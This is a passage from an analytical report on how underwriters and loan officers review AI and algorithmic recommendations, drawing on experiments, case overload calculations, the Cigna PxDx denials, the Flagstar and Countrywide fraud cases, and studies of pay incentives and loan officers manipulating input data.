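Following the signal at 50 would have led to about 18 errors in every 100 decisions, while the specialists made about 26. Their overrides therefore introduced about eight more errors than they corrected. With an AI error rate of 18%, review reduces errors only if the catch rate is more than 4.6 times the false override rate (0.82/0.18). The specialists fell short of that ratio, even though it is much lower than the ratio of 19 needed when the AI is wrong on 5% of files.

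### How showing less can improve a decision

The specialists decided better with less information because they gave their own impression too much weight when they had the full score. Someone who used the full score correctly couldn't have gained from losing most of it.

Suppose a specialist reads an application and puts the chance of repayment at 35%, while the AI score is 55. The AI has already used everything on the application, so the best estimate is 55% and she should approve. Instead, she averages the two figures to get 45% and refuses.

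Now suppose she learns only that the score is above 50. If scores are spread evenly, the average score above 50 is 75. She averages 35 and 75 to get 55% and approves. She would approve an applicant with a score of 95 whether or not she saw the exact score. Grouping borderline scores with very high ones makes the borderline ones more persuasive.

Coarsening, the paper's term for replacing a detailed score with a few broad categories, can also cause errors. If her own estimate is 20% and the score is 95, she moves to 57.5% after seeing the full score and approves the applicant. If she sees only the yes-or-no signal, she moves to 47.5% and refuses someone who would very likely repay. Coarsening is therefore useful only when it prevents more errors than it causes.

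In the experiment, specialists tended to follow the signal at 50 when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and their own view otherwise. Most of the improvement came from approving good borrowers they would otherwise have refused, especially when their own estimate was near the middle.

### Where to put the cut-off

A badly chosen cut-off removes the benefit. With a cut-off of 70, an applicant with a score of 60 gets the message "below 70", which makes a probable repayer look risky. With a cut-off of 30, an applicant with a score of 40 gets "above 30", which sounds like encouragement to approve someone who probably won't pay on time. Neither version did significantly better than no AI.

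Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that the best cut-off is usually close to the score at which someone who knew only the score would be indifferent between approving and denying. If a repaid loan earns the lender G and an unpaid one costs it L, that person would be indifferent when the chance of repayment is L / (G + L).

The experiment's bonus weighted both kinds of error equally, so G and L were equal and the cut-off was 50%. The cut-off would be 90% for the lender in the earlier example, which earns $10,000 on a repaid loan and loses $90,000 on a default. If that lender used a 50% cut-off, it would approve an applicant with a score of 70, even though such a loan loses $20,000 on average (0.7 × $10,000 − 0.3 × $90,000).

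US mortgage lenders already work with coarse signals. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, provide software that sorts applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". The category also affects how easily the lender can sell the loan, so a lender may follow it for reasons unrelated to whether the borrower will repay.

### Who used the AI, and who resisted it

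Without AI, less experienced specialists were 8 points less accurate than more experienced ones, and AI assistance closed about half of that gap. Men and women did about equally well without AI, but the yes-or-no signal at 50 improved men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6. These comparisons split an already small sample, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

Specialists who thought they had relatively little insight beyond the AI's gained 7.4 points from the signal at 50, compared with 4.2 points for those who thought they had more. The second group was mistaken in this experiment, because nobody's reading of the application helped predict repayment once the AI score was known.

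Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found something similar in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, an online experiment in which people checked facts with the help of AI predictions. Participants gave the predictions too little weight, more because they overestimated their own accuracy than because they underestimated the AI's. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Reviewers who distrust an AI can therefore still check less because of it.

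Dreyfuss and Hoong acknowledge that the fact-checking experiment found no benefit from coarser signals over full ones. Its participants weren't loan specialists and their task was different, so this doesn't refute the lending result. Still, it is a reason for insurers not to assume that hiding the score will help their own underwriters.

When the loan specialists could choose, 69 wanted the full score, 45 wanted the simpler yes-or-no signal and 35 wanted no AI. A statistical model predicted that matching the cut-off to each specialist would add another 2.5 points of accuracy, but that prediction still needs to be tested in a trial.

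### Why over-reliance was hard to detect

Automation bias requires evidence that contradicts the AI, and the loan experiment gave the specialists none. If the AI gave a high score to an applicant who later failed to pay, nothing on the application would have helped a specialist see the mistake. A specialist who followed the AI on every file would have reached 82% accuracy, the highest achievable, and nobody could have told whether this came from good judgment or from not reading the applications. Dreyfuss and Hoong say that their setting left no room for automation bias.

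The bankers' experiment had a similar limitation. The AI systems used only characteristics that the bankers could also see, and following every recommendation was the best strategy for most participants. The low rate of agreement shows that these bankers weren't deferring blindly, but not what they would do if a recommendation contradicted a document in the file.

Both tasks were also too short to show whether people would stop checking after a long run of good recommendations. The bankers made 12 choices, and the loan specialists made ten in each condition. All the information fitted on a screen, so there was no long file to leave unread. The same people might well under-rely on an unfamiliar system in its first week and over-rely on it a year later.

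Neither experiment measured the share of AI errors that underwriters catch in their normal work, and the insurance studies didn't either. Roy and Singh, and Singh and Bhowmick, tested AI systems on prepared cases, and hyperexponential asked underwriters for their opinions. None of them gave working underwriters a mix of right and wrong recommendations and counted how many wrong ones they corrected. An insurer therefore can't learn from these studies whether its underwriters catch 20% or 60% of the AI's errors, a difference that decided whether the review was worth having in the earlier example.

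Lenders' accounts of their own work suggest under-reliance on AI, but the evidence is thin. Senior lending professionals told Dreyfuss and Hoong that AI tools were "challenging to use" and easily "overridden". Wells Fargo, which faces a class-action lawsuit over alleged discrimination in lending, describes its credit-scoring algorithm as a way to send riskier applicants to more experienced specialists. If experienced people are generally less willing to use AI advice, as they seemed to be in the experiment, riskier applicants go to the staff least likely to accept the algorithm's score. That could be a mistake or a sensible precaution, depending on whether these specialists know something that the algorithm doesn't take into account.

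### When the underwriter knows something the AI doesn't

In practice, human reviewers sometimes correct an algorithm's mistakes. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, describes a lending process in which risk analysts review unclear cases and can change the decision. They may notice that an applicant's income has changed suddenly because of parental benefits, or that the applicant owns property that could secure the loan. An algorithm can overlook either fact and refuse a good borrower.

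Suppose an applicant's AI score is 40 because her income halved when she went on parental leave. If the analyst has a letter from her employer confirming that she will return to full pay in two months, an override is reasonable because the score doesn't reflect that fact. Another analyst has no such letter, but looks at the same income, age and credit scores that the AI used and overrides the score because 40 feels too low. The specialists in the loan experiment did the same, and on balance their overrides made decisions worse.

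This finding seems to carry over best. Where an AI system has proved more accurate than underwriters on a certain kind of file, they should be reluctant to override it just because they weigh the same facts differently. They have much better grounds if they can name a fact the system missed or misread. A general feeling of knowing more than the system isn't enough, since some of the loan specialists had that feeling and were wrong.

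The success of the yes-or-no signal carries over less well to underwriters with additional information, because they need to know how strong the recommendation is. Suppose the AI puts two applicants' chances of repayment at 95% and 55%, and a phone call reveals that each is about to lose a job. If this lowers both chances by 20 points, the true chances are 75% and 35%. When wrong approvals and wrong refusals cost the same, an underwriter who sees the scores should approve the first applicant and refuse the second. An underwriter who sees only that both scores are above 50% can't tell the applicants apart. If she assumes an average score of 75% for each and subtracts 20 points, she approves both.

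Dreyfuss and Hoong recognise that the best cut-off for a file depends on what the person already knows. In July 2025 they were running further experiments in which people have private information, such as notes from an interview that the AI can't access. Until such results exist, a lender whose underwriters regularly learn things by phone has little basis for hiding the score from them.

Commercial insurers should be even more careful about assuming that their AI judges risks better than their underwriters do. The dataset behind the loan model contained 300,000 applicants with known repayment outcomes. An insurer has far fewer comparable shops with fuse boxes, and because serious fires are rare, it may wait years to learn which were bad risks. Its underwriters may also have spoken to the broker or visited the building. The specialists' overrides in the loan experiment were harmful because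 the AI had better information. An insurer would need to check whether the same is true for its own files before telling underwriters to override less.

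## Case overload and the time left for each decision

An underwriter who wants to find a fact that the AI system missed has to read the file, and reading takes time. Case overload means that reviewers have more files than they can properly check in the time they have. It can be expressed as a ratio:

load = (number of files × minutes for a proper check) / minutes available

If the load is above 1, some files won't get a proper check, however conscientious the underwriters are.

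Overload differs from fatigue, which is a decline in performance after long or demanding work. An underwriter can be exhausted after a day with only four files. Overload also differs from time pressure on a single file, such as when a broker needs a quote by four o'clock in an otherwise quiet week. An overloaded underwriter may feel neither tired nor hurried, because they can finish on time by accepting half the files unread. Rest helps with fatigue and a later deadline helps with time pressure, but fixing overload requires fewer files, more reviewers or shorter checks that are just as good.

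### How AI can create overload

Before AI, underwriters did much of their checking while they prepared the file. Suppose preparation takes 40 minutes, as in Singh and Bhowmick's breakdown, and the decision another 20. Three underwriters who each work 140 hours a month can then finish 420 files a month. The insurer can't easily sell more policies than that, because an underwriter has to work through every file.

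An AI system that does the 40 minutes of preparation removes this limit. It can draft 3,000 recommendations almost as easily as 420. If a proper check of each recommendation takes 20 minutes, the three underwriters can handle 1,260 files, three times as many as before. But an insurer that sees how fast the drafts arrive may take on far more than 1,260. The check may also take longer than 20 minutes, because an underwriter who didn't prepare the file has to read at least some of it during the check.

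How often this happens in underwriting is uncertain. Neither the Hiscox executive's account of AI tools nor the time savings reported in hyperexponential's survey shows overload. Saved time becomes a problem only if the employer fills it with more files than underwriters can check.

### What happens when the caseload triples

The three underwriters have 420 hours a month between them, or 25,200 minutes. With 1,000 files, they have 25.2 minutes for each, which is enough for a proper 20-minute check. With 3,000 files, they have 8.4 minutes for each and can properly check at most 1,260, or 42%.

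Suppose the underwriters properly check 1,260 of the 3,000 files (42%) and accept the other 1,740 unread. If a proper check catches 60% of the AI system's errors, they catch only about 25% of the errors across all 3,000 files (0.42 × 60%). The table assumes that the AI system is wrong on 5% of files and that the underwriters pick the files to check at random.

| | 1,000 files | 3,000 files |
|---|---|---|
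| Minutes available per file | 25.2 | 8.4 |
| Load | 0.79 | 2.38 |
| Share of files properly checked | 100% | 42% |
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 150 |
| Caught | 30 | about 38 |
| Missed | 20 | about 112 |

The caseload triples, but missed errors rise more than fivefold. The underwriters are no less skilled and no more trusting than before. They catch slightly more errors, so a manager who counts only corrections might think the review has improved.

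These figures overstate the team's capacity, because they treat every working hour as time for checking. If each underwriter spends 40 of the 140 hours in meetings and on the phone with brokers, the team can check only 900 files a month, and even the 1,000-file caseload is too large. A monthly average can also hide overload in a busy week. If 400 of the 1,000 files arrive in one week, the team has 105 working hours for them, enough for 315 checks. The other 85 files must wait or go through unchecked, although the load for the month is only 0.79.

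### Checking some files or skimming them all

Overloaded underwriters could spend 8.4 minutes on every file instead of accepting some unread. This may lead to worse decisions, even though it sounds more responsible.

An underwriter who accepts a file unread can't catch an error in the AI system's recommendation, but also can't wrongly override a correct one. If a proper check changes 2% of right recommendations to wrong decisions, as in the earlier calculations, the review in the 3,000-file example leaves about 136 errors. That is more than the 117 that would remain if the underwriters had time for every file, but fewer than the 150 the AI system would make alone.

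If the underwriters instead skim all 3,000 files, catch 25% of the errors (the same share as before) and still wrongly override 2% of the right recommendations, about 170 errors remain, 20 more than with no review. To do as well as proper checks on 42% of the files, skimming would have to catch about 47% of the errors. That might be possible if most errors are in two or three fields that an underwriter can compare quickly with the source documents. It seems less likely if they are in long passages of free text, like the driving record in Singh and Bhowmick's courier case.

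Before choosing between these approaches, an insurer would need to measure which errors its underwriters catch with eight minutes per file and with twenty. It could also start by sending underwriters the files most likely to contain errors, which would work better than choosing files at random.

### How people use advice when a queue is growing

The calculations so far rely on assumptions about how busy people behave. In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) tested these assumptions in a laboratory experiment where participants recommended jokes to simulated customers. There were roughly 400 participants, according to *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, a University of Michigan news item about the research.

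Each customer had already rated four jokes on a scale from −10 to 10. The participant saw these ratings and chose one of eight other jokes for the customer. Some participants could click a button to get a recommendation from an algorithm, which used the same four ratings and a database of other people's tastes. Some of them had a better algorithm than others, and a comparison group had no algorithm.

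Snyder and colleagues ran five rounds of five minutes each. In the high-load version, customers arrived at random, on average one every eight seconds. A participant who spent 16 seconds on each customer would have served only about half of them by the end of a round. Participants earned more if customers liked the joke and if they got it quickly, counting the time they spent waiting. A customer who got a joke after 23.5 seconds and rated it 6.5 earned the participant 16 cents. Customers still in the queue at the end of the round earned the participant nothing.

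High load and a better algorithm each made participants more willing to use the algorithm's advice. Compared with participants who had no algorithm, those with the superior one made better recommendations and those with the inferior one made slightly worse ones. So a heavy caseload could improve decisions where underwriters would otherwise reject good advice, as the loan specialists did in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment. It would harm decisions where the AI system is worse than the underwriter, or is good on average but wrong about a particular case.

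Although working faster would have earned them more, participants with the algorithm were faster than the no-algorithm group only when the load was high and the algorithm was superior. In the other conditions, any time the algorithm saved seems to have gone into deciding whether to follow it. Snyder told the University of Michigan that workers have to trust an algorithm before they will take its advice quickly. An insurer that sets caseloads assuming that recommendations halve the time per file could therefore overload its underwriters.

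Snyder and colleagues found that participants with the superior algorithm and a high load worked especially quickly in later rounds, as they increasingly defaulted to its advice. This was a good strategy in the study, where the task was recommending jokes. A similar speedup in underwriting should worry an insurer, because productivity figures can be the same whether an underwriter has learned to check efficiently or has stopped checking.

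The experiment also showed participants the payoff from each customer they had just served, so they could learn within seconds whether a recommendation had worked. Underwriters rarely get such quick feedback. In an earlier working paper, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2022) found that the effect of load on reliance grew over time, because busier participants got more experience with the algorithm and more feedback about it. A busy underwriter gets the experience long before the feedback, so three thousand accepted recommendations may feel like a record of success before anyone knows how most of them turned out.

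The experiment supports the claim that workload affects how much people rely on advice, even when the advice stays the same. But choosing jokes is very different from underwriting a building. The task included nothing like an inspection report that contradicts the recommendation, so the experiment can't show how many such contradictions a busy reviewer would miss.

### When errors are rare

Reviewers with plenty of time may still miss errors because they seldom find any. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described it in 2005 in research on visual search, where people look for a target in an image. One explanation is that people who have searched many images without success start giving up sooner on each new one. Another is that they come to expect nothing and so demand stronger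 evidence before reporting a target.

Both explanations could apply to underwriting. An underwriter who rarely finds an error may gradually read less of each case, or explain away an odd figure because such figures are usually harmless.

But the effect could be weaker when people read files than when they search images. A person scanning an image has to decide when to stop, while an underwriter can work through a fixed list of items, such as the year of the wiring, the number of past claims, and the limit at each location. An underwriter who has to copy each item from its source document can't finish early without leaving a blank. Underwriters also have a reason to keep reading because the files contain things worth finding besides the AI's errors, such as a missing signature or something to ask the broker about.

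Other differences could make the effect stronger. People doing a visual search usually know what the target looks like, but an underwriter may be looking for a kind of error that nobody has seen before, perhaps an omission that leaves no trace in the recommendation. Stopping early also saves an underwriter more effort, because a file takes minutes to read rather than seconds.

The prevalence effect is a good reason to suspect that underwriters catch a smaller share of wrong recommendations as AI systems improve, but an insurer can't learn from visual search experiments how large the drop would be. A direct test would give two groups of underwriters the same wrong recommendations, mixed with many right ones for one group and few for the other, and compare how many each group caught.

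When the AI improves, underwriters can miss fewer errors even if their catch rate falls sharply. Suppose the AI's error rate drops from 5% to 1%, and the underwriters' catch rate drops from 60% to 40% as a result. In 1,000 files, they used to miss 20 of 50 errors and now miss 6 of 10. The greater danger is that the insurer will triple the caseload because the AI has improved. Underwriters would then have less time to look for errors in each file, though the share of files with errors would be no smaller.

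### Cigna's bulk denials

A well-documented dispute about reviewers who spent very little time on each decision comes from health insurance claims. The reviewers were deciding whether to pay for treatment that patients had already received, so the case is not direct evidence of how underwriters accept risks. It does show how a company can require a professional to sign every decision and still face the accusation that nobody reviewed the decisions.

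In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna. The software compared the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the combination wasn't on Cigna's list of acceptable ones, it sent the claim for denial to a medical director, a doctor who reviewed claims for Cigna. According to former employees, these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patient's file.

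Company documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 claims would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even working on nothing else for 280 hours, the director would have had about eight seconds per claim.

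More time alone might not have helped. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims routed for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. A reviewer who sees only a mismatch between two codes has little reason to disagree, however long the review takes. The doctor would have had to open the patient's file to find a reason, and the former employees said the system was built to avoid that.

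Cost explains much of PxDx's design. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims without review. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team developed PxDx, said that manual review of each denial would mean hiring many more medical directors. Cigna had been paying every claim for one nerve test, and it estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. The shortage of reviewing time had helped patients when Cigna paid unreviewed claims, but with PxDx the company denied claims that doctors had barely reviewed.

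Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx was "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm" but simple code-matching software used for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It also said that PxDx reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them, and that PxDx denials made up less than 1% of its claims.

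In a longer reply, Cigna said that it automatically paid 94% of the claims subject to the process, and that doctors could resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. These are fair points about the scale of the harm. But no medical director had to look at the claims that were paid automatically, so the 94% figure doesn't show how carefully the doctors reviewed the other 6%. According to ProPublica, Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of appeals would be poor evidence that the denials were right.

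Whether 1.2 seconds is too short depends partly on what the doctor has to decide. Someone can compare two codes in seconds, but judging whether a particular patient needed a test takes longer. The patients who sued Cigna in July 2023 say their health plans promised them that judgment.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California partly agreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. The judge found that Cigna's reading, which would have let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", was contrary to the plain language of the plan. He also wrote that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly can't provide oversight. When deciding a motion to dismiss, a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual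 claims are true, so the order doesn't establish how long the doctors took.

The judge also found no genuine dispute that three of the six plaintiffs had never had an insurance claim go through PxDx, and he dismissed the legal claim for unpaid benefits. He let some of the plaintiffs proceed with two claims, one for breach of duty under the federal law on employee benefit plans and the other under California's unfair competition law.

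In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, filed in May 2025, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no figure of its own. It said its medical directors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on October 30, 2026, to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Both sides proposed a schedule in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) under which they would continue filing arguments about that request until March 2027.

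## Pressure from managers, sales staff and brokers

An underwriter with plenty of time can find the error in a recommendation and still sign because objecting would hurt her too much professionally. Commercial pressure means pay, targets, superiors or business partners that make one decision worse for the underwriter than another, even if her beliefs about the file don't change.

Suppose an AI system recommends binding the policy on a shop built in 1966, but the underwriter suspects that the building still has a fuse box. She is three files behind on her daily quota, and her bonus depends on the premium she brings in. Her manager has asked for an exception because the branch is short of its target. The broker who sent the application places forty other shops with the insurer and could move them all to a competitor. These pressures make it easier for her to accept the recommendation, even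 though they have no bearing on the wiring.

### When it pays to override

A simple model shows how these burdens affect her decision. Let q be her honest estimate of the probability that the recommendation is wrong. Let k be the burden of overriding, in time and conflict, which she bears whether or not she is right. If she overrides a correct recommendation, she also bears blame of w. If she accepts a wrong one, she can expect a sanction of s.

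On average, overriding costs her k + (1 − q) × w, and accepting costs her q × s. Overriding is therefore the cheaper choice when

q > (k + w) / (s + w).

| Situation | k | s | w | She overrides if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody blames her for a mistaken override | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Mistaken overrides bring blame | 1 | 10 | 5 | 40% |
| The broker also threatens to leave | 4 | 10 | 5 | 60% |
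| Mistaken overrides bring blame, and bad files rarely come to light | 1 | 2 | 5 | 86% |

The expected sanction s is the severity of the punishment multiplied by the chance that someone traces the loss to her. Since most badly wired buildings don't burn down in a given year, s can be small even if the insurer punishes bad decisions harshly. If s falls below k, the threshold rises above 100%, and she has no selfish reason to override even when she is certain.

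The lender from earlier should refuse any loan with more than a 10% chance of default. An underwriter with a threshold of 40% would still accept a recommendation to approve a loan that she thinks has a 30% chance of default.

Her decision looks like automation bias in the insurer's or lender's records, but she read the file, noticed the problem and estimated the risk correctly. Training her to be more sceptical of AI won't change her decision, because k, s and w stay the same. Training her to read inspection reports better can help if it raises her estimate from 30% to 70%. Where the evidence supports only 30%, management has to change the consequences she faces. For example, it could stop blaming people for reasonable overrides that turn out to be mistaken, which would lower the threshold from 40% to 10%.

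The model leaves out a motive if s includes only punishment. Most underwriters would rather not approve a bad loan even if nobody ever found out, and that reluctance adds to s. A heavy caseload has the opposite effect, because it leaves underwriters less time for overrides and so raises k.

### Who read the files at Flagstar

Flagstar Bank, a large American savings bank, made mortgages that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insured against default. The government did not review loans before the FHA insured them. It relied on Flagstar's own qualified underwriters, who certified for each loan they underwrote manually that they had reviewed all the documents.

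In February 2012 the government sued Flagstar for civil fraud and settled the case the same day for $132.8 million. The US housing department's announcement (HUD, 2012) lists the government's allegations separately from the bank's admissions.

Flagstar admitted that its underwriters had not personally reviewed all the documents in every case, despite certifying that they had. In some cases, only underwriting assistants reviewed the documents for important loan conditions. Assistants also cleared conditions about borrowers' income, assets and credit without an underwriter's supervision. The bank accepted that its false certifications had led the FHA to insure ineligible loans, and that HUD lost money when these loans defaulted.

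The quotas and bonuses appear only among the government's allegations. Flagstar allegedly set daily quotas for the number of loans and conditions that underwriters and assistants had to process, and paid them substantial bonuses for exceeding the quotas. In 2008, ten underwriters each earned at least $30,000 in bonuses, and the highest earner received $82,180. Their manually approved loans defaulted more often than the average for such loans. This would be expected if the bonuses rewarded haste, but the announcement doesn't give the size of the difference or rule out that the ten handled riskier applications. The department's inspector general, HUD OIG, also reports that Flagstar admitted the delegation, but attributes the account of the quotas to the US Attorney's Office. A judge approved the settlement, but no court tried the allegations.

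The settlement required a year of outside monitoring, training for everyone involved in FHA loans, and confirmation that the senior leaders responsible for the manual underwriting process had left. HUD's list of reforms includes no change to quotas or bonuses. If the allegations were true, the training would have left the main incentive in place, although the monitoring would have made it riskier to approve a bad file.

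Flagstar seems to have paid less than the full $132.8 million. It owed $15 million at first and the other $117.8 million once it met certain financial benchmarks. American Banker's *Flagstar resolves longstanding issue over mortgage underwriting* reports that the bank later agreed to pay $70 million to resolve the matter fully.

### Countrywide's High Speed Swim Lane

Countrywide had been the biggest home lender in the United States. When the market for subprime loans (loans to riskier borrowers) collapsed in 2007, it switched its subprime division to prime loans, which it sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. That August, the division introduced a faster approval process called the High Speed Swim Lane, or HSSL, which the government's lawyers called "the Hustle" at trial.

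The government argued that Countrywide had "benched" its underwriters and replaced them with inexperienced loan specialists, who had to meet quotas and ignore quality control. Countrywide's lawyer replied that the loans were faulty, but that the bank had created the process to approve prime loans faster after it moved away from subprime lending. Both accounts come from the Los Angeles Times' *Bank of America's Countrywide ordered to pay $1.3 billion* (2014).

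A jury found Countrywide and Rebecca Mairone, the division's chief operating officer, liable for fraud. The trial judge imposed penalties of $1.27 billion on Countrywide and $1 million on Mairone. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the judgment in *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc.* (2016).

The appeals court found that the government's only examples of false statements were promises about loan quality in Countrywide's contracts with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the parties had signed before the alleged scheme began. Breaking a contractual promise is fraud only if the party didn't intend to keep it when signing, and the government hadn't tried to prove that. Otherwise, even an intentional breach isn't fraud. The judges compared Countrywide to a manufacturer that signs a contract in good faith, later has production problems, and knowingly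 ships substandard goods without saying so.

The fraud verdict no longer stands, but the appeals court did not find that the approval process was sound. It had to view the evidence in the government's favour, and that evidence included warnings from employees and internal quality reports to senior officers about the poor quality of the loans. The claim that quotas forced staff to ignore quality remains an allegation.

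Flagstar's underwriters made a new statement to the government each time they signed, and the bank had to answer for those statements when they proved false. In Countrywide's case, by contrast, the government identified no statements except the promises in the original contracts. A signature on each loan can therefore make it easier to hold a company responsible, but at Flagstar it didn't ensure that the underwriter had read the documents.

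Neither case involved an AI system. The cases also don't show how much of the bad lending resulted from quotas, because both lenders were operating around the time of a housing crash, when many loans went bad. Measuring the effect of pay requires comparing people who judge similar applications under different pay schemes.

### Paying loan officers in different ways

To make that comparison, Cole, Kanz and Klapper recruited loan officers from Indian banks for *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*. The officers typically had about ten years of experience, and the analysis covers 206 officers and 14,369 decisions. They reviewed real applications for small business loans that a lender had already processed, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. Each session contained six applications: four from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted, and one that the lender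 had refused.

Cole and colleagues randomly assigned the pay scheme for each session. In the baseline scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that was repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for refusing any application. An officer who cared only about money would approve a loan if its chance of default was below 50%. A second scheme paid for every approval, whatever happened to the loan, so that officer would approve every application. A third paid for approved loans that were repaid but took money away for those that defaulted.

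Officers approved 71% of applications under the baseline scheme. Paying them for volume raised the approval rate by about 8 percentage points. The extra approvals included both good and bad loans, but profit per loan fell by up to 5% of the size of the median loan. Under the scheme with penalties, officers were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a bad loan, and their total approvals fell by less than 4 points. Profit per approved loan rose by $149 to $176.

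Paying officers for volume didn't significantly reduce how much of each file they read compared with the baseline scheme, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful drop. This fits the idea that pressure can change a decision without making the person less attentive. The officers didn't approve everything, even though that would have earned them the most. Concern for their reputations or careers, the part of s that a pay scheme doesn't set, may have held them back.

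Penalties made officers read more of each file. When each additional section cost 3 rupees, officers facing penalties bought about one more section than under the baseline scheme. This increase disappeared when the researchers delayed the incentive payments by three months. That is discouraging for insurance and lending, where the consequences of a bad decision can take years to appear.

The distinction between costs and beliefs is less clear here, because officers paid for volume also rated the risk of applications more favourably, even though these ratings had no effect on their pay. The difference was as much as 0.16 standard deviations in the paper's main results (its introduction gives a maximum of 0.3). The officers may have wanted their ratings to justify their approvals, or they may have persuaded themselves that the loans were safer. An insurer therefore can't assume that an underwriter's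 written estimate of the risk is free from the pressure on the decision.

### A pilot at an American bank

In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a change in how a large American bank paid its loan officers. In 2005 the bank asked about half the small-business loan officers in its New England division to find new customers as well as screen applications. It cut their fixed salary by 20% and added a bonus. The total value of their loans counted for half of their performance score, and the number of loans and the speed of their decisions counted for a quarter each.

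The data covered more than 30,000 applications and 130 loan officers. The bank applied the new scheme to officers whose records were on one of two old personnel systems, so the assignment wasn't random. But the two groups' applications and loans had been similar in the year before the change.

The officers in the pilot made 31% more new loans, and their loans were 15% larger. They attracted no more applications but approved a larger share of them. Default rates rose by 24%, although the approved loans looked no riskier on paper. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers overlooked unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about the business raised in an interview.

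This matters because a reviewer who works with an AI system can often add soft information. A loan officer who ignores the interview and approves whatever looks good on paper does not correct for what the system misses. Agarwal and Ben-David also found that credit scores still predicted defaults in the comparison group but stopped doing so in the pilot group. A default model based on past loans failed in the same way, mainly for loans of unusual size. A lender that changes its bonuses may therefore find that an unchanged AI system trained on earlier loans becomes less reliable.

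### Changing the inputs until the score passes

A bank might try to remove the problem by letting software make the decision. The economist Inderst concluded from a theoretical model that credit scoring lets banks offer loan officers strong incentives without lowering the quality of approvals. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini, 2015), a randomised trial with credit committees at a bank that lends to small businesses, found that scores made lending more profitable and reduced managers' involvement in approvals.

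One weakness of automated ratings is that someone has to enter the data. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) examined 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank's software rated each application from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically rejected those worse than a cut-off. Loan officers couldn't override a rejection, but they could change the information and request a new rating. They requested an average of 1.83 ratings per application.

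The officers could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their fixed salary, based on the volume and terms of their loans but not on whether borrowers repaid. The bank also ranked them against one another at least once a week. In January 2009 it tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because of the financial crisis, so the officers had to meet the same targets with fewer eligible customers.

In one case from May 2009, an officer changed the figures for a customer who wanted to borrow €4,000 several times before booking the loan. The officer first entered a monthly income of €1,900 and existing debts of €23,000, and the software returned a rating of 12, one step too low to pass. The officer changed the income to €1,950 and the debts to €10,000, which produced a passing rating of 11. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. Finally, the officer put the debts back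 to €10,000 and booked the loan.

Repeated entries alone don't prove manipulation, because people also correct honest mistakes. Berg and colleagues found stronger evidence. The number of attempts jumped for applications that had just missed the cut-off, and when the bank moved the cut-off, the jump moved with it. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts also predicted a 10–15% higher default rate, after the researchers accounted for differences between loans, customers and officers. If the officers had only been making the data more accurate, the extra attempts shouldn't have predicted more defaults.

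Defaults were also more common when officers made the changes quickly, and when they lowered a customer's recorded debts or expenses, which are easier to falsify than income because the bank kept a salary certificate on file. The later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), reports that manipulation was widespread and that low performers did more of it towards the end of the year. It estimates that the officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

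The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, so the officer and the software appeared to agree. The researchers found the earlier attempts in a separate risk-management system, which most loan officers didn't know recorded them. An insurer that judges its human review by override rates could also mistake changed inputs for agreement. If an underwriter changes "fuse box" to "wiring updated" and runs the AI system again, the final file contains a recommendation to bind, a human approval and no override. Unlike when an applicant lies to the underwriter, here the underwriter knows the information is false.

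### When sales pressure corrects a refusal

Sales staff can reasonably reply that underwriters refuse too many good applicants when nobody challenges them, since wrong refusals rarely come to light.

The model supports this argument. Suppose the AI system wrongly recommends declining a sound shop. The underwriter expects a sanction of only 1 for letting the refusal stand, while an override still takes 1 in effort and brings 5 in blame if it proves mistaken. Her threshold is (1 + 5) / (1 + 5), or 100%, so she never has a selfish reason to override. Then the broker calls to complain. An override would now spare her a long argument, which changes k from 1 to −3 and lowers the threshold to 2/6, or 33%. If she thinks there is an even chance that the refusal is wrong, she now has a selfish reason to override it.

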